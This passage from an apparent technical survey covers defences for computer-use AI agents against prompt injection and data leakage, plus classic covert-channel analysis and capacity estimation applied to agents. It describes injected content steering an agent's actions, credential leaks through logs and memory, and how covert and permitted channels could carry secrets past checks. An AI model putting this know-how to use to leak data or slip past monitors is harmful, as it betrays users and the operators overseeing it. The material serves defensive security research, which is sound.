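Choudhary and colleagues argue that masking and restricted replies are not enough, because the agent can still use a reply in any way. Their system, Secure-CUA, makes the agent decide in advance how it will use the reply.

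In one example, a shop manager asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The review could contain an instruction to put the text in the Title field instead. Even if the agent correctly chooses Description, a misleading advertisement could make it click on Title. Secure-CUA treats choosing the wrong action and locating the wrong target as separate failures.

At each step, the system covers the untrusted regions with numbered placeholders. A model looks at the masked screen and writes a short program, called an *action transaction*, which specifies what to ask about the hidden regions, what type of answer to accept and how the answer may affect the action. An isolated model reads the review only after this program is written. The program receives the text as a reference that it can pass along but not read, and produces one action, which types the text into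 the Description field.

Another model finds the Description field on the masked screen, without seeing either the review or the advertisement. The system checks that the target is an editable field, inserts the text and takes a new masked screenshot. The agent then writes a transaction for its next step, so, unlike CaMeL-NOVA, it doesn't have to foresee the whole task.

Choudhary and colleagues define the two protections mathematically. Let *T* be the trusted part of the screen, *U* the untrusted part and *a* the chosen action. *Generation integrity* requires

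*a* = *f*(*T*, *e*(*U*))

where *e* extracts the permitted information from the untrusted part and *f* builds an action from it. The transaction fixes both functions before anything reads *U*. In the example, *e* returns the review's text, and *f* can use it only as the text to type. The review can change what appears in the Description field but not which field the agent uses.

*Grounding integrity* concerns the step from an action to a click. It requires the click to land on the object the action names, and this must be the same object the agent would have found from *T* alone, whatever *U* contains. Choudhary and colleagues prove that both properties hold for the whole task if they hold at every step and the agent can act only through the system's own commands.

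They tested ordinary performance on 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, including a forum, a shop and a code repository. Secure-CUA completed 6,000 runs, five of each task with each of three frontier models.

| | Undefended agent | CaMeL-NOVA's design | Secure-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 55.12% | 13.17% | 53.55% |
| Plans | One action at a time | Whole task in advance | One action at a time |
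| Planner sees | Whole screen | Nothing | Trusted parts of the screen |

Some results differed greatly from the averages. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did 20.4 percentage points better than the undefended agent on the shop's administration pages, perhaps because masking removed clutter. With Claude Opus 5, it did as much as 13.4 points worse in one setting. Secure-CUA used 10.3% more tokens overall and took about three times as long, at around seven minutes per task.

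Nearly half of its questions about hidden regions were requests for free text, which a system limited to numbers and fixed choices could not have returned. So sealed references seem to explain some of its usefulness.

These runs included no attacks, so the case for Secure-CUA's security rests on the proof and its assumptions. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand, from 18 entries for the forum to 123 for the shop's administration pages, and the proof assumes that they cover everything an attacker can control. It also assumes that the application's developer is trustworthy, that the system's own code is correct, and that the model locating the target is accurate. The implementation works only on websites.

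Secure-CUA also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. In the payroll example, it would stop a web page from choosing which field the agent fills in, but the page could still supply a false tax rate. The number would need a separate check, such as SA-CUA's list of acceptable answers.

All these systems trust the user's request, so none would have stopped the credential theft in Anthropic's internal exercise. They also do little to prevent careless disclosures that involve no attacker.

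### Checking the effect instead of the click

A click on a web page often sends a network request, which is much easier to interpret than a pixel position. The request might identify a particular loan and the operation "approve". Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) use these requests in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* to avoid the difficulty that had led several of the same researchers to expect only probabilistic defences.

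The COBRA system has a planner write a branching program in advance, as CaMeL-NOVA does. For each branch, it also fixes which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. A proxy compares every outgoing request with those limits, and permissions from one branch do not carry over to the next. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA asks the user while it is still planning.

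COBRA's planner also writes five programs and merges them into one. This gives the agent more fallbacks, capturing gains of repeated attempts without running the task five times.

On 101 tasks designed to test branch steering and related attacks, attackers succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner. They never succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the separate-planner agent's performance on harmless tasks. With individual protections switched off, the attacks aimed at them succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, so the attacks could work.

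The result weakens the claim that data-flow defences for these agents can only be probabilistic, at least on the web. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it breaks the limits in force, so its count of zero successful attacks leaves out harmful choices that those limits allow. The strictest checks also need an approved description of each site's operations. Without one, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, which would not have prevented the upload to a stranger's account through Anthropic's own interface. COBRA also doesn't check actions that don't go through a web request or a connected tool, such as deleting a local file by dragging it to the bin.

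Many agents can also reach the same effect by several routes. Someone might require approval before an agent uses a dialog box to share a code repository, but the agent might still share it with a typed command that nobody thought to check, even if no hostile web page is involved. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, therefore put the final check where the change becomes permanent, which they call the *sink*.

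Their protocol first translates each request into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, on what, for whom and with what kind of data. The system applies the policy to that description, so a click and a command with the same effect get the same decision. If the policy allows the action, the system issues a ticket for that route. The sink checks the ticket again immediately before making the change.

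The second check matters because, after approval, the repository's name might come to refer to a different repository, or the user's permission might expire. If the agent switches from the dialog box to the command line, the system cancels its ticket and requires a new one, since the command may have different default settings. The sink then issues a receipt. Without a valid receipt, the system reports the outcome as unknown, so that the agent doesn't assume the action failed and repeat it.

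Zhu and Wang's system also tracks data across two actions that would look harmless separately. If an agent reads a confidential document through a graphical application and then tries to send its contents to an outsider through another tool, the document's label follows the data from the application to the tool. The system blocks the message unless the user has specifically permitted that disclosure.

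The tests covered 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces: graphical applications, the command line, programming interfaces, scripts and MCP servers. Across 1,732 scenarios, a guard on the graphical interface alone was right 33.3% of the time, a single policy shared by all interfaces 83.1%, and the full protocol 100%. The 292 scenarios that the shared policy got wrong involved a switch of route, a change after approval or a forbidden combination of reading and sending.

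Zhu and Wang built these synthetic scenarios around the failures their protocol addresses, so the perfect score shows that the design works as specified, but not how many routes an operator would overlook on a real desktop. The protocol cannot protect a route that nobody has listed. An unrestricted command line is a particular problem, because a short script can produce effects that no list anticipates. Zhu and Wang recommend replacing it with narrowly defined commands or leaving it out of the protected system. Their rule for confidential documents also doesn't follow data through the clipboard, screenshots, shared files or the timing of the agent's actions.

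## Listing the channels that remain

All the defences described so far leave some routes open, and a defender needs a list of those routes before deciding which to close. Operating-system researchers developed systematic methods for compiling such lists in the 1970s and 1980s, and a security course at UC Davis (2026) still teaches the main methods.

The methods are all ways to find the same pattern. Gligor describes a covert channel as a variable inside the trusted computing base, plus the operations that can alter it and the operations that can reveal it to someone the policy excludes. In Millen's disk quota example, the variable is the amount of free space. One process alters it by creating files, and the other observes it when its own request for space fails.

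| Method | What the analyst starts from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Information-flow analysis | A formal specification or source code, with a label for each variable | Flows that the analyst cannot prove legal |
| Shared resource matrix | Any description of the operations, even a manual | Variables that one process can alter and another can view |
| Noninterference | A formal specification, or possibly source code | A proof that one process cannot affect another, or the step where the proof fails |

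### Information-flow analysis

The program statement "a := b" moves information from *b* to *a*, so a secrecy policy requires *a*'s label to dominate *b*'s. A flow-analysis tool derives such a requirement for every statement, combines the requirements along each path through the program, and passes them to a theorem prover. If the prover cannot prove them, the flow may be a covert channel, and a person has to investigate it.

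This method misses no flow in the specification or code it covers, and software can do much of the analysis, one function at a time. Its main weakness is false alarms. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, 68 requirements could not be proved, but only 14 of the flows involved caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

Many false alarms arise because the analyst has to give every variable a fixed label. In Secure Xenix, IBM's B2 system, the right label for one message-queue variable depended on which process was using it. Flow analysis flagged this variable even though the system's permission checks prevented any illegal flow. A later method first identified which operations could alter or reveal each variable, then applied the label rules only when the actual labels were known. Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix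 took two programmer-years.

Millen recalls that people used the early flow tools only a few times, because the tools required formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing. A specification may also omit code that matters. SCOMP's formal specification left out a significant amount of code, including code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring. The developers had considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but its variables could still have provided storage channels.

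### The shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer's 1983 method takes less preparation. The analyst draws a table with the system's operations as rows and its shared variables as columns, then marks which operations can read or modify each variable. The analyst then adds indirect reads. If an error code depends on how much disk space is free, an operation that returns the code also reads the free space, even though it never reports the amount.

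Gligor's example from Secure Xenix uses slightly different marks. *A* means that an operation can alter the variable in a way that could carry information, *a* means that it can alter the variable only in a way that could not, and *V* means that it can view the variable. The part shown here covers three shared resources that processes can use up.

| Operation | File table | Message identifiers | Process table |
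|---|---|---|---|
| creat (create a file) | A, V | – | – |
| open (open a file) | A, V | – | – |
| fork (start a copy of a process) | a | – | A, V |
| msgget (obtain a message queue) | – | A, V | – |
| msgctl (manage or remove a queue) | – | A | – |
| wait (wait for another process to end) | – | – | A |

The analyst reads down each column. Some operations alter the file table, which tracks open files, and some view it, so it might carry information between two processes that the policy keeps apart. The fork operation also changes the file table, but only by raising the count of processes that use an existing entry. If that count had its own column, fork would have no mark under the file table, and the analysis should still find the same channels.

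The UT Austin lecture *Detecting Covert Channels* stresses that the matrix only suggests where to look for channels and does not itself identify them. The analyst dismisses a column with both kinds of mark if the two processes are allowed to communicate anyway, if the information would be useless, or if the sender and receiver are the same process. Any such column that remains is a potential channel.

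Filling in the cells also takes some thought. Suppose a certain file always exists after an operation runs, whether or not it existed before. Someone who runs the operation knows that the file exists, but hasn't learned this from the operation, so the lecture would not count the operation as reading.

The method works on source code, hardware and plain-English descriptions. It avoids many false alarms because internal variables do not need labels. In principle it covers both storage and timing channels, though it offers no specific help in finding timing channels. Its results apply to the system as a whole, so an analyst cannot use it to prove a new operation safe in isolation.

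According to Millen, analysts liked the matrix partly because they could fill it in from just a summary of the system's commands, although experts advised against this. Gligor shows the risk by comparing a matrix based on the Xenix manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

### Noninterference and unwinding

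Noninterference starts from the property the defender wants and tries to prove it. The analyst treats the trusted computing base as an abstract machine that receives inputs from processes and returns outputs. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from process *Y*, and let *Y*(*w*) be the output that *Y* then receives. Let *w*/*X* be the same sequence with every input from process *X* removed. *X* does not interfere with *Y* if, for every such sequence,

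*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*)

In the disk quota example, *X* is the highly classified process and *Y* is the less classified one. Suppose *X* fills the disk and *Y* then tries to create a file. *Y* receives an error, but the same request succeeds if *X*'s inputs are removed. The two outputs differ, so *X* interferes with *Y*.

Checking every possible history would take forever, but Goguen and Meseguer's *unwinding theorem* (1984) reduces the problem to checking single steps. Two states of the machine are *Y-equivalent* if *Y* could never distinguish them, whatever *Y* did next. Goguen and Meseguer proved that *X* does not interfere with *Y* if and only if every input from *X*, in every state, leads to a state Y-equivalent to the one before.

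To apply the theorem, the analyst labels each state variable as visible to *Y* or hidden from it, and treats two states as equivalent if their visible variables match. The proof must then show that *Y*'s results depend only on the visible variables, that *X*'s inputs cannot change those variables, and that hidden variables cannot influence them later. In the quota example, the proof fails under either label for the free space, which reveals the channel. It fails if the free space is labeled hidden because *Y*'s error message depends on it, and if it is labeled visible because *X* can change it.

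This approach avoids false alarms when the labels are well chosen, but Millen cautions that a poor choice of what *Y* can see brings them back. Hand proofs may be impractical for a large system, and in 1993 Gligor knew of no automated tools that could handle one. He recommended the method for showing that trusted processes are isolated from each other, and considered it less suitable for an operating-system kernel with many shared variables. Analysts did use it to find covert channels in LOCK, a secure kernel of the 1980s.

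The result also depends on what the abstract machine includes. If the specification leaves out how long each reply takes, a proof based on it cannot rule out timing channels.

### Potential and real channels

Any of these methods can list channels that nobody could use. In UNIX, for example, the operations for reading and writing a file share one internal function. Some flows inside that function occur only during a write, so the read operation can never trigger them. Similarly, the operation that changes a file's size frees disk space only when it shrinks an existing file.

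Gligor calls a channel *real* only if there is a workable scenario for using it on the running system, and *potential* until then. People have to make this distinction by hand, but the work is manageable because there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows from which they come. Millen writes that Bob Morris, a former chief scientist at the US National Computer Security Center, answered "Yes" when somebody at a workshop asked whether anyone had ever maliciously tried to exploit a real channel.

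The Orange Book does not prescribe a search method, but Gligor's guide rejects ad hoc, undocumented methods that evaluators cannot repeat on test cases they choose. Evaluators must judge the search as well as its results, and without a repeatable method they cannot tell a system with few channels from one that nobody examined carefully.

Some real channels result from a particular design decision. UNIX will not delete a directory that still contains files, so a user at a lower classification level can learn whether a directory holds higher-level files by trying to delete it. Multics allowed such deletions, so it did not have this channel. Removing it from UNIX would break programs that rely on the refusal. Other channels are *fundamental*, meaning they appear in every operating system that enforces the policy. These include channels that come from sharing a processor, memory or data bus,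 which no change to the software's specification can remove.

### An inventory for computer-use agents

Researchers have recently begun listing the routes by which agents leak information, mostly to build benchmarks. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) name seven: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produce. They used 1,000 scenarios and five models that are now old, including GPT-4o, to test systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others.

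El Yagoubi and colleagues measured three of the seven routes on a large scale. Private information that the task did not require appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one of the three routes leaked in 68.9% of runs, so an auditor who checked only the final outputs would have missed leaks in 41.7% of runs. The researchers count unnecessary sharing inside the system as a leak even if no outsider sees it. This standard is strict, but the messages and memories may be stored where an attacker or the infrastructure provider could read them.

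In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and two related systems. They planted credentials containing unique markers and searched nine output channels for the markers, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and the system's own log. This check is easy to repeat, but it finds only exact copies. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which reuses AgentLeak's seven routes, notes that agents often paraphrase private information when they delegate a task.

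The table combines these lists with the documented weaknesses of window systems and Anthropic's products. The operator's policy determines which routes are permitted, so the third column describes the usual case.

| Route | Shared resource | Permitted or covert | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Images of windows on one display | Permitted for windows the agent may see; otherwise a violation | Kilpatrick and colleagues |
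| Clipboard | Copied data, and the messages that arrange a transfer | Permitted for an authorised paste; covert in the messages around it | Shapiro and colleagues |
| Window events | Redraw notices and the limited supply of windows | Covert | Shapiro and colleagues |
| Shared folders | Files the agent shares with the user or other agents | Permitted | Anthropic; Niu and colleagues |
| Approved network services | Accounts and functions at an allowed address | Permitted | Anthropic |
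| Link to the model | Requests to the model's provider | Permitted | Anthropic |
| Memory kept between sessions | Stored notes that later sessions load | Permitted | Anthropic; El Yagoubi and colleagues; Niu and colleagues |
| Logs | Records of the agent's actions and data | Permitted for authorised readers | El Yagoubi and colleagues; Niu and colleagues |
| People who read the output | Messages, calendar events and notes | Permitted | Goel and Gurevych |

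Most of these routes are permitted, which makes the older methods less useful. Under Kemmerer's procedure, an analyst dismisses a channel if the two parties may communicate legally anyway. That makes sense when the sender may send any of its secrets by the legal route, but an agent that is allowed to email a customer is not allowed to send the customer everything it knows. The upload to a stranger's Anthropic account also used a permitted address. An inventory for an agent therefore has to record who may receive what through each permitted route, as well as any unintended routes.

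Logs are an easy channel to overlook because they exist to help the defender. Niu and colleagues found that an agent's log could contain unredacted credentials, and that a harmless request could lead the agent to read the log and reveal them. Scores on the log tasks varied greatly between models. On SeClaw, a more secure variant of OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, where 1 is fully secure, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03.

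The agent benchmarks search text and files for private information, so they would not detect a timing channel or a signal through shared hardware. An operator who relies on their lists would miss the fundamental channels that Gligor described.

### A desktop without a complete specification

The older methods relied on a trusted computing base with a fixed set of operations that somebody could list. Even for Secure Xenix, a careful search took years of skilled work. A commercial desktop is much larger, and its applications add more operations. The basic X protocol alone has 120 operations and 15 or more types of object, so a matrix of them would have at least 1,800 cells, without dividing the objects into attributes or including any applications.

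Outside analysts would have to base much of a matrix for Windows or macOS on manuals, and the Xenix comparison suggests they would miss many entries. A matrix also describes one system, so a software update could make it wrong.

Using the agent's actions as the rows would make the table smaller but not more informative. The row for a left click would have a mark in nearly every column, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

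A thorough search is still feasible for the smaller parts of the boundary, such as a network proxy or the EROS display server. The operator can also shorten the list by leaving applications out of the agent's session.

### A program that interprets meaning

Flow analysis needs rules for how each step of a program carries information from its inputs to its outputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this *flow arithmetic* and describes it as an open challenge for language models. In its example, a coding agent needs a secret key to upload software to one server. Access control can limit whether the agent gets the key, but it can't ensure that the agent uses the key only for that upload. To verify that, the defender would have to follow the key through the model, which has no readable statements like "a := b".

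The cautious solution is to assume that everything a model writes may depend on everything it has read. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives the planner's context the combined labels of all the information in it. To stop those labels from becoming too restrictive, it can hide selected information from the planner. On AgentDojo, it completed a wide range of tasks securely with a modest loss of usefulness. Its formal guarantee, *explicit secrecy*, covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of action, such as whether it clicked "Approve".

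*GIF* (2026) argues that noninterference is too strict a goal for language models. Any *token*, a word or part of a word, may slightly affect every later one, so a ban on all influence would forbid almost everything. GIF instead measures influence by making small changes to the model's internal representation of a piece of text and calculating how much the probabilities of possible outputs shift. The policy can require intervention if the shift is large enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests "soft" labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each labelled input. The defender would still have to decide how finely to divide the model's context into labelled pieces.

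Such measurements could help a defender rank the flows, but Schroeder de Witt's objection to other limits on leakage applies to a threshold too. Schroeder de Witt also argues that learnt agents have no complete specification of their behaviour, so a defender cannot expect to find and remove every channel.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead checks the meaning of the output. A separate call to a language model receives only the protected records and the agent's proposed output, and approves the output only if it is unrelated in meaning to those records. This could catch a paraphrase that a search for exact markers would miss. But the verdicts may vary between runs or between models, and an evaluator applying Gligor's standard would want to know how consistent they are.

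A defender can also keep private text away from the model. *AOHP* (2026) describes an operating-system layer that replaces private text with typed references before the agent sees it. Trusted components handle the actual text and check where it is going and for what purpose. The design addresses a gap in ordinary application permissions, which cannot track data as it moves between applications, tools, memory and outside services. This leaves fewer flows to trace through the model, but it covers only data that the system recognises as private.

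Systems that keep more detailed records of where data came from and who may receive it have a similar dependence. *SPA* (2026) points out that these systems' guarantees hold only if each tool's separate policy is correct and complete. The guarantees don't cover a route that a tool's policy omits.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* calls its list of seven routes complete only for its own threat model. An operator can reasonably call a list complete for a particular set of applications, tools and recipients, but has to review that claim whenever one of them changes, even if the change is a new defence. In Niu and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw sent notifications as free text, and the model decided whether to include a credential. SeClaw replaced this with a structured tool with a required message field, and credentials began to appear in that field.

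The effect of SeClaw as a whole depended on the model. With GPT-5.4, the share of data-flow tasks that leaked credentials fell from 67.8% on OpenClaw to 14.4% on SeClaw. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 32.2% to 41.1%, although the leaks were less serious on average.

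## Estimating how much a channel can carry

After listing the channels, the defender needs to decide which to address first, and so estimates how fast each could carry information. A channel that could leak a password in a second needs attention before one that would take a year.

### Counting the possible messages

The mathematics comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information by counting the messages a sender could have chosen. A choice between two equally likely messages is one bit. A teletype character carried five bits, because the machine had 32 symbols and 2⁵ = 32.

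Shannon defined the *capacity* of a noiseless channel as

*C* = lim log₂ *N*(*t*) / *t*, as *t* → ∞

Here *t* is a length of time, and *N*(*t*) is the number of different messages that take exactly that long to send. The base-2 logarithm converts this number into bits, and dividing by *t* gives a rate. The limit of this rate as *t* grows is the rate the channel can sustain in the long run. Jonathan Millen applied this definition to covert channels in 1989, and Gligor recommends the resulting method.

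Suppose a channel has two signals, each lasting 20 milliseconds. A sender can send 50 signals in one second, which makes 2⁵⁰ possible messages, so the capacity is 50 bits per second.

If the two signals last for different times, *t*₁ and *t*₂, the number of messages of length *t* is *N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − *t*₁) + *N*(*t* − *t*₂), because every message ends with one signal or the other. For large *t*, this number grows in proportion to *xᵗ*, where *x* is the largest solution of *x*^(−*t*₁) + *x*^(−*t*₂) = 1, and the capacity is log₂ *x*. Shannon used an extended version of this equation for the telegraph, where a dash takes twice as long as a dot and two spaces can't follow each other, and got 0.539 bits per unit of time.

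Security documents still usually call a channel's capacity its *bandwidth*. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, object that engineers already use that word for the range of frequencies in a signal, which is only one of the things that determine capacity. Millen joked that the misuse suggested the estimates were not very rigorous.

### Two estimates for Secure Xenix

Gligor also gives a simpler formula, which needs only average times:

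*B* = *b* / (*T*r + *T*s + 2*T*cs)

*T*s is the average time the sender takes to set the shared variable. *T*r is the average time the receiver takes to read it and prepare for the next bit. *T*cs is the time the computer takes to switch processes, and it counts twice because control must pass to the receiver and back. The factor *b* depends on the coding and is normally 1. When *b* is 1, the formula is one bit divided by the average time needed to send it, assuming zeros and ones are equally common.

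Gligor applied both methods to two channels in Secure Xenix, running on an IBM PS/2 personal computer. For the first channel, *T*r was 12.1 milliseconds, *T*s was 3.05 milliseconds, and the two switches took 6 milliseconds. The total is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47.3 bits per second.

| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| *T*r + *T*s + 2*T*cs, in milliseconds | 12.1 + 3.05 + 6 | 1,730 + 13 + 6 |
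| Simple formula, in bits per second | 47.28 | 0.572 |
| Millen's method, as Gligor prints it | 47.63 | 0.512 |
| Millen's method, recalculated | 47.63 | 0.744 |

The printed result for the second channel seems to conflict with Gligor's statement that Millen's method always gives the maximum. The sender can use a code with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the best possible code must be at least as fast as that one.

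The mistake appears to be in the last step of the arithmetic. Gligor's printed solution for the second channel, *x* = 1.00051598, satisfies the equation, but the capacity in bits per second is 1,000 × log₂ *x*, which is 0.744, not 0.512. With this correction, Millen's method gives the higher figure for both channels, as it should.

The size of the gap is also consistent with the signal times. On the second channel, some signals took about three seconds and others less than half a second, so a sender could gain a lot by favouring the short ones. On the first, three of the four possible times were within half a millisecond of each other and the fourth was 30 milliseconds, so a sender could gain less this way. Gligor reports that the two methods differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix when zeros and ones took similar times.

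Another reason Gligor prefers Millen's method is that it makes the analyst write down a realistic account of how the channel would work, which exposes any disagreement about what the measured times include.

### Why estimates leave out noise

Other programs on a computer interfere with a covert channel by changing the shared variable at the wrong moment, or by running between the sender and the receiver and delaying both. Gligor cites an analysis in which this interference cut capacity by up to about 75%. The capacity estimate still has to exclude interference, because a defender cannot count on other programs being busy, and a personal computer at night may be running almost nothing else.

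*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) shows how much a channel's capacity can depend on other users. In a toy example, three people share a two-position switch, and every action by any of them flips it. One person looks at the switch to learn whether another has flipped it an odd or even number of times. If the third person does nothing, each look reveals one bit. If the third person's flips are equally likely to be odd or even in number, a look reveals nothing. If they are even in number 90% of the time, the capacity is about half a bit per look.

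A noninterference proof would fail in all these cases, since one person's actions can change what another sees. Millen calls that approach pessimistic because it assumes an attacker may know or control everyone else's behaviour. That assumption is appropriate for a defender who wants an upper limit on what the channel can carry.

Analysts apply the same reasoning when they take measurements. A typical shared variable in UNIX had between ten and forty operations that could alter or reveal it, and Gligor tells analysts to use the fastest. They should measure the switching time perhaps a hundred thousand times and keep the smallest value. They should also ignore the time that sender and receiver spend synchronising, because nobody can predict what the two have agreed.

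An estimate can be too high. One UNIX operation frees disk space only when it shrinks a file, but it runs faster when it enlarges one. An analyst who timed the faster case would overestimate the leak, and a defender who slowed the system based on that estimate would do so for no benefit.

A computer-use agent's fastest operation depends on what the operator allows. An agent that can only click and type is limited by the model's replies, which take seconds. If it can also run scripts, its operations can be as fast as those of ordinary software, which take milliseconds or less. No published measurement covers a whole agent desktop, so an operator would have to time both the model's replies and the scripts.

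### Channels that add up, and channels that stop

Estimating channels one at a time can make a system look safer than it is. If two programs can use several channels at once, the channels' capacities add up. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second would each fall below a limit of 1 bit per second, but together they could carry 9. Channels used one after another can also carry more, because several bits may share a single switch between processes. For a quick upper estimate, Gligor suggests setting the switching time to zero and adding the resulting capacities of channels used at the same time.

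The Orange Book did not require developers to consider such combinations. Gligor thinks developers should consider them anyway, and that anyone assessing the threat to a particular installation needs to.

Capacity also fails to describe a channel that works only briefly. Moskowitz and Kang imagine one that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first moment and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero because Shannon's definition averages those 100 bits over a time that grows without limit.

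Their other example is a channel that keeps slowing down but never stops. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. The capacity is again zero, yet a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 units, so zero capacity does not rule out leaking a short secret.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose using a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. It sets a joint limit on a message's length, transmission time and accuracy. For instance, a rule might forbid any channel from delivering a 20-bit code with 90% accuracy within eight hours. Accuracy matters because a damaged message can still be useful. Someone who receives five digits of a six-digit code has only ten possibilities left to try.

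This measure suits agents better than a long-run average does. An agent session in a temporary sandbox may last ten minutes. Every channel inside the sandbox then disappears, but it is too late to prevent earlier leaks.

In an interview with MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, Millen said that defenders mainly want to know whether a channel can be used repeatedly to yield a large or unlimited amount of information. That priority makes sense for an archive of documents, but a defender who followed it would overlook the 20-bit code. Millen also pointed out that information in Shannon's sense may not be useful to the person who gets it. Shannon had set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a bit of a password and a bit of wallpaper count equally toward a channel's capacity.

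### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book's section on the subject, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gave developers an idea of how fast was too fast.

| Capacity, in bits per second | Advice |
|---|---|
| Over 100 | High, and inappropriate in a system that claims to be secure |
| 1 or more | Reduce where the system can still perform acceptably |
| Over 0.1 | Provide a means of auditing the channel's use, wherever possible |
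| Under 1 | Acceptable in most settings |

The figure of 100 came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time, because it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it. The limit of 1 was a compromise, since many slow channels were deeply embedded in system designs and would have been expensive to reduce.

These numbers are out of date. According to Millen, the terminals in question were ASR-33 teletypes, and channels through shared hardware run at thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Even the "acceptable" rate of 1 bit per second would leak a 512-bit encryption key in under nine minutes. Millen adds that the thresholds were only guidelines, which officials kept revising.

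Gligor also doubted the values, saying that no specific policy justified them. The danger depends on what the system is for, which the developer may not know. It also depends on the channel, since a fast one may be hard to use. Channels through the processor's scheduler could reach 5 to 300 bits per second in theory, but background activity disrupted them and programs had little control over the schedule. The second Secure Xenix channel was far slower but free of noise, so Gligor considered it more likely to be used in practice.

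The range of classification levels on the machine matters too. If a system holds only Secret and Top Secret material and nothing can leak below Secret, Gligor thinks even 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable. The same rate could be unacceptable if Top Secret data might reach people with no clearance.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security measures, no longer gives fixed numbers. Under it, organisations estimate the maximum rate of each channel. They can also reduce that rate to a value they choose, and measure it in the system's working environment, where it may differ greatly from the laboratory figure. Organisations should consider what rate they can accept, but the catalogue gives no default, and an office that has never thought about covert channels will have no idea what value to choose.

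### A satellite archive and an encryption key

Gligor uses two cases to show how widely sensible limits can differ. One system processes up to 10,000 satellite pictures of farm crops, each with 512 × 512 points at 8 bits per point, or about 2.1 million bits per picture. The other generates 64-bit encryption keys that are used for one login session of about eight hours.

| | Satellite pictures | Encryption key |
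|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | 2.1 million bits each | 64 bits |
| Capacity of the channel, in bits per second | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Time to leak one item | About 200 seconds | Under 11 minutes |
| Limit that Gligor suggests, in bits per second | 10,000 or more | 0.002 |

At 10,000 bits per second, a spy could extract up to 18 pictures an hour, or less than 0.2% of the archive. Extracting the whole archive would take more than three weeks, and an auditor would probably notice long before then. Gligor calls the threat negligible.

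A channel 100,000 times slower would still leak the key in 640 seconds. The attacker could then use the key for most of the session, and an auditor would have little time to spot the leak. At 0.002 bits per second, the leak would take almost nine hours, and the key would have expired by then.

The reasoning in the satellite case holds only because no single crop picture matters much. If one of the 10,000 showed something sensitive, and the malicious program could tell which, it could leak that picture in 200 seconds instead of taking three weeks to leak them all. Gligor partly allows for this by recommending separate, trusted software for information about where the pictures came from.

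Anthropic also relies on the size of a secret to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In 2025 it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic aims to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed becomes very difficult, even for someone who has broken into much of its network.

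If a model's weights fill one terabyte and outgoing data is limited to one megabyte per second, stealing the weights would take more than eleven days. The same limit would let a password out in far less than a thousandth of a second, so limiting the rate does not protect short secrets.

### The arithmetic of a screen

A computer-use agent handles both kinds of secret at once. A screenshot of a 1920 × 1080 display contains about 50 million bits before compression, but the part worth stealing may be only a few dozen bits.

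| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screenshot, uncompressed | 50 million | 19 months | 16 years |
| 16-digit card number | 53 | 53 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Six-digit login code | 20 | 20 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Whether a payment was approved | 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Even compressed to a twentieth of its size, the screenshot in the first row would still take about a month to leak at 1 bit per second. A defender should worry about the other rows instead because, as Schroeder de Witt argued, a capable agent can pick out the most harmful fact to leak.

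The Orange Book's limits offer little protection for short secrets such as login codes and card numbers. A channel slow enough to fall below the book's audit threshold could still leak a login code in a few minutes. Many login codes would have expired by then, but a card number would still be usable because it stays valid for years.

Permitted outputs can carry much more than these covert channels. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, can carry up to 800 bits, which is enough for twelve of Gligor's encryption keys. A covert channel would need more than 13 minutes to carry as much at 1 bit per second, and over two hours at 0.1 bits per second. An agent permitted to send one such message a minute can send up to 13 bits per second on average.

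The 800 bits are an upper limit for a message that may contain any characters. Ordinary English carries less because, as Shannon observed, some letters and combinations are much more common than others. A reviewer who insists that every sentence make sense and serve the task leaves even less room for hidden content. But if nobody checks the message, an agent under an attacker's control can leak the six digits by simply typing them into it, which takes up 48 of the 800 bits.

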